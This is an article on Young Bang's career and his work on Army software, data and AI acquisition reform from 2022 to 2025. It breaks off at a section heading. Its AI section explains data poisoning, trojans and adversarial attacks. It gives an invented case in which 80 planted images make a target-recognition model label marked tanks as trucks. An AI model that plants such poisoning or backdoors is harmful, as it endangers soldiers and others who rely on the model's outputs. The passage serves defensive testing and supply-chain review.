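# Young Bang: his career in the technology industry and in US Army acquisition

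## Education, early career and appointment to the Army post

Young J. Bang is an American technology executive and former Army officer. From March 2022 until early 2025 he was principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition, logistics and technology, the second-ranking civilian in the office that buys the US Army's weapons, vehicles, radios and software. He came to the post after more than twenty years in telecommunications and government consulting. His superior asked him to improve the way the Army buys and builds software, uses data and develops artificial intelligence (AI). He has since returned to industry, most recently as president of Two Six Technologies, which sells technology to national security agencies (GovCon Wire, *Two Six Technologies Promotes Young Bang to President*).

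### How the Army buys

In the military, acquisition covers deciding what to buy, having it developed and tested, buying it and keeping it in repair. The Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, or ASA(ALT), heads this process in the Army. The abbreviation also refers to the official's office. The president appoints the assistant secretary from civilian life with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistant Secretaries of the Army*, the job's principal duty is the "overall supervision" of acquisition, technology and logistics.

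Much of the job's authority is delegated. Brent Ingraham, the nominee in 2025, described the delegated roles in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Brent Ingraham*. The holder can serve as the Army's acquisition executive, its senior procurement executive, the official in charge of contracts for services, science adviser to the Secretary of the Army and head of research and development. The role of acquisition executive matters most for weapons and software. The acquisition executive chairs the council that reviews the Army's programs, and appoints and evaluates the program executive officers.

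Those officers run the program executive offices, each of which manages a group of related products such as aircraft, missiles, soldiers' equipment, or sensors and electronic warfare. Program managers under them run the individual projects and are responsible for cost and schedule. The Army had twelve such offices before it reorganized them in late 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *The Army is changing its acquisition structure. Here are the details*.

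Army acquisition officials share control of their programs with the Pentagon, Congress and other parts of the Army. A large program must pass a series of formal reviews, called milestones, at which a designated official decides whether it may go on to the next phase. For the biggest programs, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition and sustainment can keep that decision or delegate it. These "major" programs are ones that the under secretary designates as such or that are expected to cost more than $480 million for research and development or $2.79 billion for procurement, in 2014 dollars. The Army had fifteen of them in July 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System* (2025). Congress provides the money, and another part of the Army takes the lead in writing the requirements, which state what a new system must be able to do. Acquisition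 officials can press for better requirements. Ingraham told the senators that Army programs had suffered from unclear ones and from an unwillingness to make timely trade-offs when a technology was immature.

Congress requires the ASA(ALT) to have a principal military deputy, an active-duty officer with acquisition experience, who may serve as acting assistant secretary for up to a year if the top job falls vacant. The same section of the code does not mention a civilian principal deputy. The best guide to the division of labor is a position description from about 2017, the Center for Presidential Transition's *Assistant Secretary for Acquisition Logistics and Technology*. At that time, the assistant secretary managed the policy and staff side through the civilian deputy, including procurement, research and technology, acquisition policy, budget planning, exports and several other offices.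 The program executive offices came under the military deputy.

That description predates Bang's appointment by five years, and an assistant secretary could have rearranged the work in the meantime. If it still roughly held, Bang supervised the people who wrote the rules, while the program managers who applied them to equipment such as helicopters and radios reported through a general. He could have changed how the whole Army contracted for software without being in charge of any software project, but he would have needed those managers to carry out any policy he issued.

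The Army has since dismantled much of this structure. In November 2025 it announced six portfolio acquisition executives, each accountable for requirements, contracting, testing and upkeep in one area of capability (U.S. Army, *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, 2025). Most of the old program executive offices moved under them, and by July 2026 the Army was calling the former offices Capability Program Executives (Breaking Defense, 2026).

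### From West Point to Atlas Research

Bang's parents brought him from South Korea to the United States when he was five and supported the household through low-wage jobs, according to *The Army operates cutting-edge systems under new leadership* (Hagan, 2022), a profile by the Army's public affairs staff. He graduated from the US Military Academy at West Point in 1993 with a bachelor's degree in leadership and systems engineering. *ASEM cadets receive mentorship from an Army senior modernization leader* (Yoo, 2023), the academy's account of a visit he made there, confirms his class year and subject.

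For the years after that, the record rests largely on biographies that Bang or his employers appear to have supplied. The dates come from NDIA's *Young Bang*, a speaker page from the National Defense Industrial Association for a 2022 conference. The fullest account of his consulting work is Scrum Alliance's *Young Bang*, a profile from his time at Atlas Research that reads like a company biography. The alliance certifies people in Scrum, a method of running software projects in short cycles. Trade press independently covers his job at Atlas and the firm's sale. The biographies describe growth but don't credit him with specific revenue or contract totals, so they are better evidence of where he worked than of how well he did.

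NDIA's chronology also differs from the Army's profile on Bang's military service. It lists him as serving from 1993 to 1998, with the rank of captain and postings at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, in Korea and at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Hagan gives eight years as an officer, but includes time in the Army Reserve. Bang probably spent five years on active duty and about three in the Reserve, which would fit both accounts, though neither source dates the Reserve service.

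He then worked in telecommunications for three years. From 1998 to 1999 he was a senior manager in product development, pilot operations and manufacturing at Ciena, which makes equipment for fiber-optic networks. From 1999 to 2001 he managed product development projects at MCI WorldCom, then one of the largest American telephone companies. He spent the next year at KPMG Consulting as a solution architect, someone who works out which combination of hardware and software will meet a client's need.

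NDIA mentions start-ups in Bang's career during the dotcom period without naming them, and Hagan writes that he helped "start and sell several successful companies". No company in the dated chronology is described as one he founded. The only sale that can be matched to Hagan's statement is that of Atlas Research, which was already ten years old when Bang joined.

The longest entry by far is Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm that does much of its business with the federal government, where Bang worked from 2002 to 2018. NDIA gives a single title for all sixteen years, partner and senior vice president, which is presumably the rank he reached and not the one he started with. The Scrum Alliance profile breaks the later part of this period into three jobs, without dates:

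- In the firm's health business he worked on health information technology for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration.
- He then led the data science and AI practice for defense and intelligence clients, inside what Booz Allen called its Innovations Group.
- His last job there was in the civilian-agency market, which took in the justice, homeland security and transportation departments, the State Department and the postal service. The profile describes his concerns in that job as "growth, innovations, and technology".

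A government contractor grows by winning contracts. It first looks for agencies that have a problem and the money to solve it. Once it has a particular contract in view, it begins "capture", which means learning what the customer wants, recruiting partner companies and shaping an offer, often well before the government asks for bids. Under many of these contracts, the government picks several companies, sets the general terms and a ceiling, and then invites those companies to compete for each order as the need arises. Other companies cannot bid directly for the orders. The Scrum Alliance profile lists Bang's experience with several contracts of this type. A later biography, Potomac Officers Club's *Young Bang*, adds responsibility for profit and loss, and work on both the buying and selling sides of mergers.

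In 2018 Bang joined Atlas Research, a Washington consultancy, where he became chief growth officer. Atlas teamed up with DMI, a contractor that had won one of eight places on a seven-year Air Force contract. GovCon Wire quoted Bang on the digital support the two companies would offer the Air Force's management offices. Booz Allen, his former employer, held another of the eight places and was now a competitor.

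Atlas was mostly a health business. It had built a strong position at the Department of Veterans Affairs, including a share in a joint venture with a place on a health care contract worth up to $1 billion. In August 2021 Customer Value Partners, a business and technology consultancy, bought the company and took on about 170 of its staff, as Washington Technology's *Customer Value Partners acquires Atlas Research* reported. The parties did not disclose the price. According to NDIA's biography, Bang's business experience made Atlas ready for a sale, but nobody outside the company seems to have tested that claim.

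Outside his main jobs, he taught information technology to undergraduates at Georgetown University and sat on the board of the Society of Asian Scientists and Engineers. In 2012 he helped publish a technical standard for biometric identity checks.

Before his appointment, Bang had worked mostly on the seller's side of government contracts, spending most of two decades at firms that advised federal agencies or built systems for them. He also had three years of experience in product development and had led an AI practice for a time. He knew how contractors read a government solicitation and what it cost them to answer one. It is unclear from the biographies whether he had ever managed a large software product through years of use.

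### The appointment and its terms

The Army appointed Bang on 8 March 2022. Douglas Bush, then the ASA(ALT), announced the appointment six days later in *Congratulations to Our New PDASA* (Bush, 2022). Bush emphasized his new deputy's "extensive experience in the private sector software industry", a somewhat generous description, since Bang's career had been in consulting. Bang was to look for ways to improve how Army acquisition "develops, procures, and updates software, uses data, and develops AI", help change how the Army budgets for software, and advise Bush on everything else that came before the office.

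Bush wanted the Army's three kinds of software money synchronized. Congress funds research and development, procurement and maintenance through separate accounts, each with its own permitted uses. This suits a truck, which engineers design, a factory builds and mechanics then repair. But programmers keep writing new code long after soldiers start using a program, and the same team's work can look like development one month and maintenance the next.

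Bang described the job more broadly. Speaking of new technology, he told Hagan, "I can help the Army build it and buy it." He wanted faster acquisition, realistic testing with feedback from soldiers, and more recruits who understood the technology and had experience applying it. These were aims for his first months in office, and in May 2022 there were no results yet to judge them by.

Bang was a political appointee. The 2024 Plum Book, the official list of federal posts that an administration can fill by political appointment, records Bush as a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee and Bang as a noncareer appointee on the senior executive pay scale. The administration in power chooses noncareer appointees from outside the permanent civil service, without a Senate vote, and they normally leave when it does. Bang could therefore expect to serve less than three years unless the Biden administration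 won a second term.

This was not unusual, since the principal deputies to the Army's four other assistant secretaries have the same code. Another noncareer appointee on the list, Margaret Boatner, shared Bang's responsibility for reform under Bush, as deputy assistant secretary for strategy and acquisition reform. Her office may deserve some of the credit for policy changes during these years.

### The size of the budget

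Safe Pro Group, which Bang joined after he left the Army post, said in a March 2025 press release, *Fmr. Principal Deputy Asst. Secretary of the Army, Young J. Bang, Joins*, that he had "assisted in the management of" a research and procurement budget of more than $71 billion for fiscal 2024. The company said this included two channels of military aid: the president's power to send allies equipment from American stocks, and a fund for Ukraine's security.

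The Army's own number is much lower. The U.S. Army's *Army FY 2024 Budget Overview* (2024) lists a request of $39.2 billion for that year, about a fifth of the Army's total request, with $23.4 billion for procurement and $15.8 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation. The following year's request was $38.5 billion, according to the U.S. Army's *Army undersecretary outlines future investments*.

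Emergency spending bills then raised the 2024 total. Including that money, the Department of Defense puts the Army's actual figures at $40.5 billion for procurement and $17.1 billion for research and development, or $57.6 billion together. Ammunition received the largest share of the increase. The Army had requested $3.0 billion for ammunition and ended the year with $10.2 billion, according to the account totals in the Department of Defense's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2025). The Pentagon's total still differs from Safe Pro's by more than $13 billion. The aid that the company mentions may explain the difference, but its release gives no breakdown. The safer figures for the Army's own research and procurement funding that year are about $58 billion received and a little under $40 billion planned.

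The budget lines closest to Bang's responsibilities were far smaller. For fiscal 2024 the Army requested $283 million for AI and machine learning, $469 million for moving to the cloud and improving its data systems, and $84 million in a research account for software and digital technology. These sums exclude much of the software in weapons, which the Army pays for through the weapons' budgets.

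## Software, data and contracting reform, 2022–2025

The Army's buying process suits trucks better than software, and separate budget accounts are only part of the reason. In *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), the transcript of a House Armed Services Committee hearing that March, former Pentagon acquisition chief Ellen Lord says that when the military buys software as if it were hardware, officials set rigid requirements and run a long competition. Years later, she says, they pay for costly upkeep contracts to adapt software that is often obsolete on delivery.

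Requirements for Army software could run to 600 pages, according to Margaret Boatner, the deputy assistant secretary for acquisition reform, in AFCEA's *U.S. Army Gets Aggressive on Software Reforms*. Nobody can know in that much detail what soldiers will need from a program years ahead. Such long requirements also tend to rule out existing products, since none will meet every one.

The split between development and maintenance money also made an organization responsible for improving code it had not built. Under the old model, one office developed a program and then handed it to the Army Materiel Command, which maintained it from a central fund, according to the U.S. Army's *PEO EIS to change the way it acquires software*. Testing also came late, in one large event, when a programmer might be trying to repair code written eighteen months earlier.

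Boatner said that new releases used to come every three to four years. But Brig. Gen. Wayne Barker, who ran the Army's intelligence and electronic warfare programs, said in DefenseScoop's *Army software directive aims to improve speed, agility against modern threats* that parts of the force in Europe were already updating software every two weeks. In the Middle East, some programs had responded to a new enemy technique within a day.

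All of this was known before Bang arrived. Richard Murray, a Caltech professor who co-chaired a 2019 Pentagon study of software, told the House hearing that his report mostly rephrased one from 1987, which listed more than 30 earlier reports. The Pentagon created a separate acquisition pathway for software in 2020. In July 2022, less than five months after Bang arrived, Bush described it as "close to a default" for the Army's new software efforts, according to AFCEA's *The Army Harnesses Software Acquisition Pathways*.

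### Army Directive 2024-02

The Army announced its new software policy on 9 March 2024. The directive, *Enabling Modern Software Development and Acquisition Practices* (U.S. Army, 2024), is dated 11 March. It sets policy and assigns responsibilities for adopting modern methods. These methods include agile development, in which teams deliver small pieces of working software and revise them as users respond, and DevSecOps, which makes security checks part of the same cycle.

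Much of the credit for the directive belongs to Jennifer Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software. In Federal News Network's *How the Army makes software a front and center focus*, she said her office had driven most of the technical content, and Boatner had turned it into a directive and coordinated it across the Army. The under secretary and the vice chief of staff then met monthly with the organizations assigned tasks. Swanson did not mention Bang. He promoted the directive in public, but his role in drafting it is unclear.

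The U.S. Army's *Army announces new policy to drive adoption of agile software development practices* (2024) describes a policy under which programs were to replace long requirements documents with short, high-level statements of need, and to keep soldiers involved so that the details could change. Boatner said some early statements were no more than ten pages long. Contracting officers were to use the software pathway as much as possible, divide large purchases into modules and choose contract types that left room for requirements to develop.

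The Army agreed to stop repeating every test a vendor had already run. Swanson described a pipeline in which a vendor submits at most a couple of weeks' worth of code at a time. Automated tools test the code's function and security, the team fixes what fails, and users try the result. The Army would still check the software on its intended hardware and run operational tests with soldiers where needed. This saves time but makes the Army more dependent on the quality of the vendor's evidence.

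Programs were to plan for continuous development instead of handing software to another organization for maintenance once it was "finished". The Army's office for enterprise information systems planned this change for its own projects. Its managers would keep each program throughout its life and receive the money directly, but they would still have to decide whether each piece of work needed research funds or maintenance funds. The Army could end the handovers itself, but only Congress could merge the research and maintenance accounts.

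The directive contained twelve initiatives. In May 2024 Boatner said that most were due within three to five months. The U.S. Army's *Army Software Modernization Directive—Initiative 8—Implementation Plan* (2024), which covers cybersecurity, is dated 12 December, nine months after the directive, so it was either late or had a longer deadline than most. The Army also set up a software contracting center at Aberdeen Proving Ground and a team of experts to help programs adopt the new methods. By May the team had two members. Boatner said that some programs were now releasing software every twelve, six or even two months, but she didn't name them or say how many.

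### The argument over fixed prices

Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the seller delivers a defined product for an agreed sum, whatever it costs to make. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the seller's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a time-and-materials contract, it pays for hours worked at set rates, up to a ceiling.

Bang told a June 2024 conference that the directive "doesn't want us to default to firm-fixed-price", as GovCon Wire's *Young Bang Details Army Efforts to Modernize Acquisition Processes* (2024) reported. He still favored fixed prices for specific products, but for software services he wanted to "buy capacity", meaning a team's working time, which the Army could redirect as it learned more. Swanson said in Breaking Defense's *Army attempts to reassure industry on software acquisition* that a fixed price is a big risk because requirements change while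 developers are at work. A seller who carries that risk tends to charge for it, according to *Software Runs the World, But At What Price?*, a guide from the Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency.

In a hypothetical case, the Army wants an app for ordering truck parts, and a company expects the work to cost $2 million. The company asks for a fixed price of $2.4 million, which includes $200,000 of profit and $200,000 to cover unexpected costs. Halfway through, soldiers try an early version and find that they often have no network where they repair trucks. The app must work offline, which will cost the company another $600,000.

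| Contract | The Army pays | The company's result | Who bears the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, offline use not in the specification | $3.1 million, after negotiating a $700,000 change | $500,000 profit | The Army |
| Fixed price, offline use already in the specification | $2.4 million | $200,000 loss | The company |
| Cost-plus, with a set fee of $200,000 | $2.8 million | $200,000 profit | The Army |
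| Time and materials, at rates 10% above cost | $2.86 million | $260,000 profit | The Army, up to the ceiling |

A fixed price protects the Army only if someone thought to require offline use before the contract was signed. Otherwise the Army must negotiate with a company that already has the job, or accept an app that doesn't work where soldiers need it. Under the other two contract types, the Army is buying capacity, so it can tell the team to build the offline mode, drop $600,000 worth of less important features and keep the bill at $2.2 million. But the company has less reason to hurry, and the Army needs people who can judge the team's work.

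Critics told Breaking Defense in August 2024 that the Army was wrong to make cost-plus contracts the default. These contracts require special accounting, including records of hours worked by employees in government-defined grades, which few commercial software firms keep. Bill Greenwalt, a former congressional staffer who helped write acquisition law, said that nobody in the world develops software on a cost-plus basis. Even if he is right, paying for developers' time is ordinary, because the contract agency's guide lists time and materials and fixed price as the two typical ways to fund development.

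Warren Katz, who chairs a trade group for commercial technology companies, had a better objection. He argued that existing products could probably meet much of the Army's need, so there was no reason to risk developing new ones. Swanson agreed that commercial software should have a fixed price, and she promised to remove outdated labor categories from the Army's draft documents. How often the Army needs new code remained in dispute, and the figures Katz gave for the size of the software industry do not settle that question.

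Bang's example of buying capacity was the planned Modern Software Development contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army meant to choose up to 20 vendors in February 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Army Plans Awards For $10 Billion Modern Software Development Contract*. Instead, it paused the contract that month to check it against the new administration's priorities and canceled it in March without an award, as Washington Technology's *Army nixes planned $10B agile software development contract* (2025) reported. Four months later, the Army announced a licensing agreement with the software company Palantir, also worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The agreement combined 75 existing contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

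Federal policy then moved the other way when President Trump ordered agencies on 30 April 2026 to make fixed-price contracts their default. Agencies may still use other types if they justify them in writing and, above certain values, get senior approval, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026). Brian Miller, president of the consultancy BMNT, which itself works for fixed prices, supports the order's direction. But he warned in Federal News Network's *Fixed price contracts in a world of uncertainty* (2026) that fixed pricing breaks down when the government asks a vendor "to price ambiguity", a point close to Bang's argument.

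### Linking the Army's databases

Swanson wrote in *Innovation Exchange Lab opens virtual doors to enable more rapid Army modernization* (2024) that most Army systems had their data locked inside them. Swanson objected to solving this by copying everything into a single store, or "data lake", because such a store can quickly become disorganized and constant copying clogs the limited networks soldiers use in the field.

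The Unified Data Reference Architecture, or UDRA, takes another approach, called a "data mesh". The principal deputy's office gave the instruction to develop it, and Swanson's staff did so with the Army's chief information officer. Each part of the Army, such as logistics, keeps its own data and publishes selected portions as "data products". A product might be a short report on the parts a unit needs to keep its tanks running, drawn from several sources on inventory and performance. Every product includes a description of its contents. Users search these descriptions and fetch only what they need, while software enforces the sharing rules. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Unified Data Reference Architecture* lists the main principles, one of which is that users do not keep or pass on copies.

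The Army released version 1.0 of its Unified Data Reference Architecture (UDRA) on 22 March 2024. In 2022 Swanson had planned to start writing UDRA into solicitations during fiscal 2023, according to the U.S. Army's *Demystifying data across the force*, but the first full version came about six months after that fiscal year ended. Breaking Defense reported that the standards would become mandatory for all Army programs. Swanson was more cautious in Schere's *Army releases first version of Unified Data Reference Architecture* (2024), saying that at least new programs would have to comply and that the Army had yet to work out what to do about existing ones. UDRA is a set of rules, so publishing it did not connect any databases. Companies could test their products against the standard in an online lab.

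Bang believed better data had to come before AI. Breaking Defense called cleaning up the Army's data the "first and fundamental step" in his plan. Bang said the Army had a huge amount of data but had "not mobilized or managed it well". He expected industry to write better algorithms than the Army could. The Army would contribute military data that companies could not get elsewhere, which they would use to retrain their models. To supply that data reliably, the Army first had to know what it had and keep it in usable form. The data would then go to Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for developing and testing AI.

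### Bang's account in October 2024

Bang and Swanson reviewed their progress on 16 October 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association of the US Army. Bang summarized it as "Acquisition at speed, production at scale", according to *Accelerating Army Digital Transformation* (Flisi, 2024), an article for the Army's acquisition magazine. He said the office had put digital capabilities first for two and a half years to improve performance and security while watching costs. Swanson said software approvals that once took four months could now take a week or even a day, but the article does not give an average or name a program.

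In Federal News Network's *Army modernization from the technology point of view*, Bang joked that he "was brought in to be the T in ALT", the technology part of his office's name, and shared the credit with the Army's requirements, testing and information offices. One of his examples was the XM30, the planned replacement for the Bradley fighting vehicle. Companies already design vehicles as digital models, but the Army had been asking them to convert the models to paper for its reviewers. The XM30 had just completed its preliminary design review using only digital material. Bang said this had sped up the evaluation but did not say by how much. He also admitted that the Army would never have all the experts it needed and would have to rely on industry.

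### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the services' acquisition policies two months later. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) found that the Army's software policies supported continuous cycles of design, testing and delivery, and noted that the March directive covered contracting and funding for them. It did not find the full approach in the Army's policies for other acquisition pathways, which cover most equipment. Officials from nine programs across the services varied in how well they understood the approach. The review, based on policy documents and interviews, confirms that the Army had changed its written rules. It did not measure how long software releases or approvals took, so Boatner's and Swanson's figures remain officials' claims.

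In June 2025, GAO reported that seven Army air and missile defense projects had not fully applied leading development practices. Most used 3D modeling, but with static models and preset data, which suggests that the XM30's digital methods were not yet typical.

The Army's new battlefield network is a more recent test of the 2024 directive. It uses the software pathway, and soldiers try out versions at regular exercises, in line with the directive's aims. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the network when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost, although it had identified about $3.3 billion in costs through fiscal 2026. The network's better practices can't all be credited to the directive, because in March 2025 the defense secretary made the software pathway the preferred route for software in all the Pentagon's weapons.

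The Army still had trouble buying ordinary software in 2026. Danielle Moyer, executive director of the Army Contracting Command, said that the Army held separate contracts for identical products and had no dedicated framework for pricing software, according to ExecutiveGov. Her command had cut more than three-quarters of its supplementary contracting rules in twelve weeks. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Seeks Faster Software Buying Through Contracting Changes*, she said she still had to train her staff to buy software differently.

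## Buying AI and managing its risks

Outside AI models were hard for the Army to trust because even their makers often cannot explain a particular answer. A model consists mostly of numbers adjusted during training, so engineers cannot check it by reading its code as they can with ordinary software. Bang still expected outside models to be better than the Army's own. In August 2023 he said that the Army needed industry's algorithms to "catch up to China in this space", according to Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China* (2023). In June 2024 he told an Amazon conference that he wanted to adopt them "as fast as y'all are building", according to Defense One's *Army to seek industry help on AI* (2024).

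At a May 2023 conference covered in AFCEA's *Project Linchpin Aims to Be the Keystone for Army Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bang said he would "literally" kick vendors out the door if they promised a complete solution. He wanted companies that did one part of the work extremely well.

Bang's condition was that the Army check outside models before using them. He usually named these dangers:

- Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later gives wrong results. A target-recognition system that learned from corrupted images could misidentify friendly forces, according to the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*.
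- A trojan is harmful behavior that someone has hidden in a model. The model works normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular symbol in a picture. Poisoned data is one way of planting a trojan.
- An adversarial attack leaves the model alone and alters what it sees. A carefully designed pattern on a vehicle, for example, might make a sound model overlook it.

In April 2024 Bang said that such attacks were "out there", on both the commercial and the military side, according to DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* (2024), but he did not describe any on the Army's own models. Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief* reported Swanson's sweeping claim that any commercial language model learning from the internet was poisoned, though she did not think the Army's data was.

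### Project Linchpin

Bang argued that these risks were easier to manage in an environment the Army controlled. Project Linchpin was meant to provide one, but the idea came from the program office for intelligence and sensors. That office was developing TITAN, a ground station that collects data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors and helps soldiers find targets. TITAN's requirements included AI, but its managers had no established way to buy it.

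Bharat Patel, who became Project Linchpin's product lead, argued that the Army could not afford to have every program manager build a separate system for training models. He took the case to the head of his office in August 2022 and briefed Bang's office in September. The Army announced the project in October, according to DefenseScoop's *Project Linchpin aims to set Army on sustainable path toward integrating AI* (2023). Bang wanted the project's pipeline to eventually serve the whole Army, not just its sensors.

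Patel and Anderson, in *Project Linchpin*, a set of slides from 2024, lay out the work in roughly this order:

1. The Army collects sensor data and stores it securely. Until the new data architecture was ready, Patel planned to send teams to each program to fetch data by hand.
2. People mark what each image or recording contains, with help from software. Artificial examples can fill gaps.
3. A company or an Army team trains a model on this data in a secure environment, or retrains one that already exists.
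4. Testers measure how well the model performs, try it with users and look for trojans and weakness to adversarial attacks.
5. The Army sends the model to the cloud or to a battlefield network. It keeps the model separate from the surrounding software, so that it can replace one without rebuilding the other.
6. Results from the field come back. If the model meets new kinds of data and its accuracy falls, a problem known as model drift, the Army retrains it and sends it out again.

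Retraining matters because a model that works in one place may fail in another. Patel said a model built for Europe would not work "out of the box" in the Pacific, where even the trees are different. He and an Army colleague had warned elsewhere of an intelligence sensor that confuses a school bus with a tank.

In September 2023 Booz Allen Hamilton, Bang's former employer, and the software company Red Hat won Linchpin's first contract, a combined $2 million for six months of research with an option of up to five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards contracts for first AI program of record* (2023). The companies were to work out how the Army could trace what went into a model, observe how it behaved and replace its parts.

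The project entered the planning phase of the software pathway on 1 November 2023. Officials had hoped to award contracts for the pipeline by April 2024, but Patel was still waiting for the contracts that month. He said in Defense One's *The Army is trying to identify all the obstacles to adopting AI* (2024) that his team was doing "some basic model training" to work out its procedures and standards, not to produce models that performed well.

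More money went through the Army's small-business research program, which pays small companies to develop technology the Army might use. The program's first open call for AI drew 420 proposals and led to 39 contracts worth nearly $6 million in total, according to the U.S. Army's *Army awards nearly $6 million for AI/ML technologies*. Volkwine (2024) reported in *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* that by fiscal 2024 the program had nearly $102 million in active AI projects at about 75 companies.

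Linchpin's share of this was modest. *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) put it at nearly $10 million for five companies in fiscal 2024 and estimated $45 million for the following year. Volkwine and Lusher both supported the program as Booz Allen contractors. Forecasts of the program's total AI spending for fiscal 2025 changed from $150 million or more in April 2024 to $105 million in June and $114 million in October, so they are a poor guide to what companies received.

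In late 2023, Bang asked the program's director to use prize competitions to find defenses against attacks on AI. The first competition offered up to $370,000 in prizes and $8 million in follow-on contracts.

In August 2024 the Army planned to become the first service with a program of record specifically for AI, but not until 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. A program of record has its own approved line in the military's multi-year budget. Patel and Anderson made a narrower claim, calling Linchpin the Army's first AI-focused program of record.

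Even that was premature in budget terms, because the fiscal 2024 budget documents listed Linchpin only as part of TITAN. HigherGov's *Tactical Intel Targeting Access Node (TITAN) EMD* also lists money for an AI operations platform under TITAN. None of these accounts compares the Army's budget with those of the other services, so "the Army's first" is the safer description.

By November 2025 outside experts liked the idea of Linchpin but were less confident about its prospects. In European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025), Alan Shark of George Mason University said that the Army's sensor data had long been scattered, unlabeled or "dirty", and that the Army had too few skilled staff of its own. Bradley Boyd of the Hoover Institution, who had not worked on the project, worried more about the last steps of the pipeline. An enemy can quickly make a recognition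 model obsolete by changing how its equipment looks, and Boyd thought military networks were too weak to get a replacement model to soldiers without delay.

Sek Chai was more positive and said programs across the Army were already adopting parts of Linchpin's approach. But his company, Latent AI, had won a Linchpin contract through one of the prize competitions.

### The AI bill of materials

Bang also wanted to know how AI models were built. Software companies already produce bills of materials, which list a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw in one of them affects their software. In May 2023, Bang said the Army was "toying with the notion" of an equivalent for AI, the AI-BOM, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army may ask defense industry to disclose AI algorithms* (2023).

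By August he was calling AI-BOMs "critical". He invited companies to object, and predicted that some might answer, "That's basically RIP." He tried to reassure them that the Army did not want their intellectual property: "we're not going to reverse engineer it to put you out of business". *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (Demarest, 2023) quotes both remarks.

That autumn the program office asked industry how to produce such a document automatically, with replies due by 1 December, ExecutiveGov reported. The proposed AI-BOM had three parts: a list of software components; a description of the model, its training data, settings and intended use; and a history of where the data came from.

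None of the press accounts names a company that objected, but the worry is understandable because a company's choice of data and training settings may be much of what makes its model better than a competitor's. Bang's reply addressed the Army's intentions, but not the chance that the documents might leak or that a rival working for the Army might see them.

On 22 April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army was working on an "AI summary card" instead. He compared it to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* (2024), the Army would make up for the missing detail by improving its own ability to test models.

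An invented example shows how much detail the Army gave up. A company offers the Army a model that finds tanks in aerial photographs. The company began with a free model from the internet and trained it further on 100,000 pictures, 60,000 from a commercial supplier and 40,000 from public websites. Most of the pictures show desert. An enemy has planted 80 pictures on those websites of tanks marked with a small yellow square and captioned as trucks. The finished model gets 95% of the company's test pictures right, because none of them contains a yellow square. In battle, the enemy could paint the square on its tanks, and the model would label them as trucks.

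| Problem | Summary card | AI-BOM |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 poisoned pictures and the trojan they create | No sign of it, and the 95% score looks good | Shows that 40,000 pictures came from public websites, but not that 80 are bad |
| A software library with a known security flaw | No sign of it | Lists the library, so the Army can look it up |
| Too few pictures of forests | Visible only if the intended use mentions desert | Visible if the history of the data is detailed enough |
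| A camouflage pattern that fools even a sound model | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Testers with the AI-BOM would know to start with the pictures from public websites, though it would not expose the trojan itself. Testers who had only the card could try thousands of photographs without thinking of a yellow square.

The security company Trail of Bits answered the Army's request and published a summary, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*. The company supported the idea but warned that a list of components could never provide a complete security audit. For example, an attacker who controls the order in which a model receives its training data may be able to poison the model, and the list would not record that. The Army's version also left out hardware, such as graphics processors that may leak data, and outside AI services that a product might depend on.

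Trail of Bits advised the Army to record how people had labeled and altered the data, and to combine the AI-BOM with data cleaning, searches for anomalies and checks on the computers used for training. It also saw a need for a machine-readable database of known AI weaknesses.

Its most awkward point for the Army was that practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away". The Army wanted to extract the information automatically, so the AI-BOM might have been difficult to implement even if no vendor had objected. The Army remained interested in the technique. In October 2024, Trail of Bits was a finalist in one of the Army's AI competitions with a tool for creating AI-BOMs and searching them for weaknesses.

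The idea had returned as a recommendation by 2026. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy lieutenant for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, proposes a standard AI-BOM for all the services. It would cover the model, its data, its training history, any ready-made models inside it, its software, the results of attacks by testers, and the government's rights to use each part. The attack results are the most useful addition to the Army's version, because they could reveal the camouflage problem in the example.

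Courtney has some support from Congress, which indicated in a statement accompanying the defense policy law of December 2025 that rules on software bills of materials should also apply to AI "where feasible", though this is weaker than a requirement. Courtney expects transparency rules to cause friction with some vendors but argues that they would leave the military with more willing partners. In 2024 Bang put vendors' cooperation ahead of full disclosure. The pressure for speed has grown since then. In January 2026 the defense secretary told the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

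### The 100-day and 500-day plans

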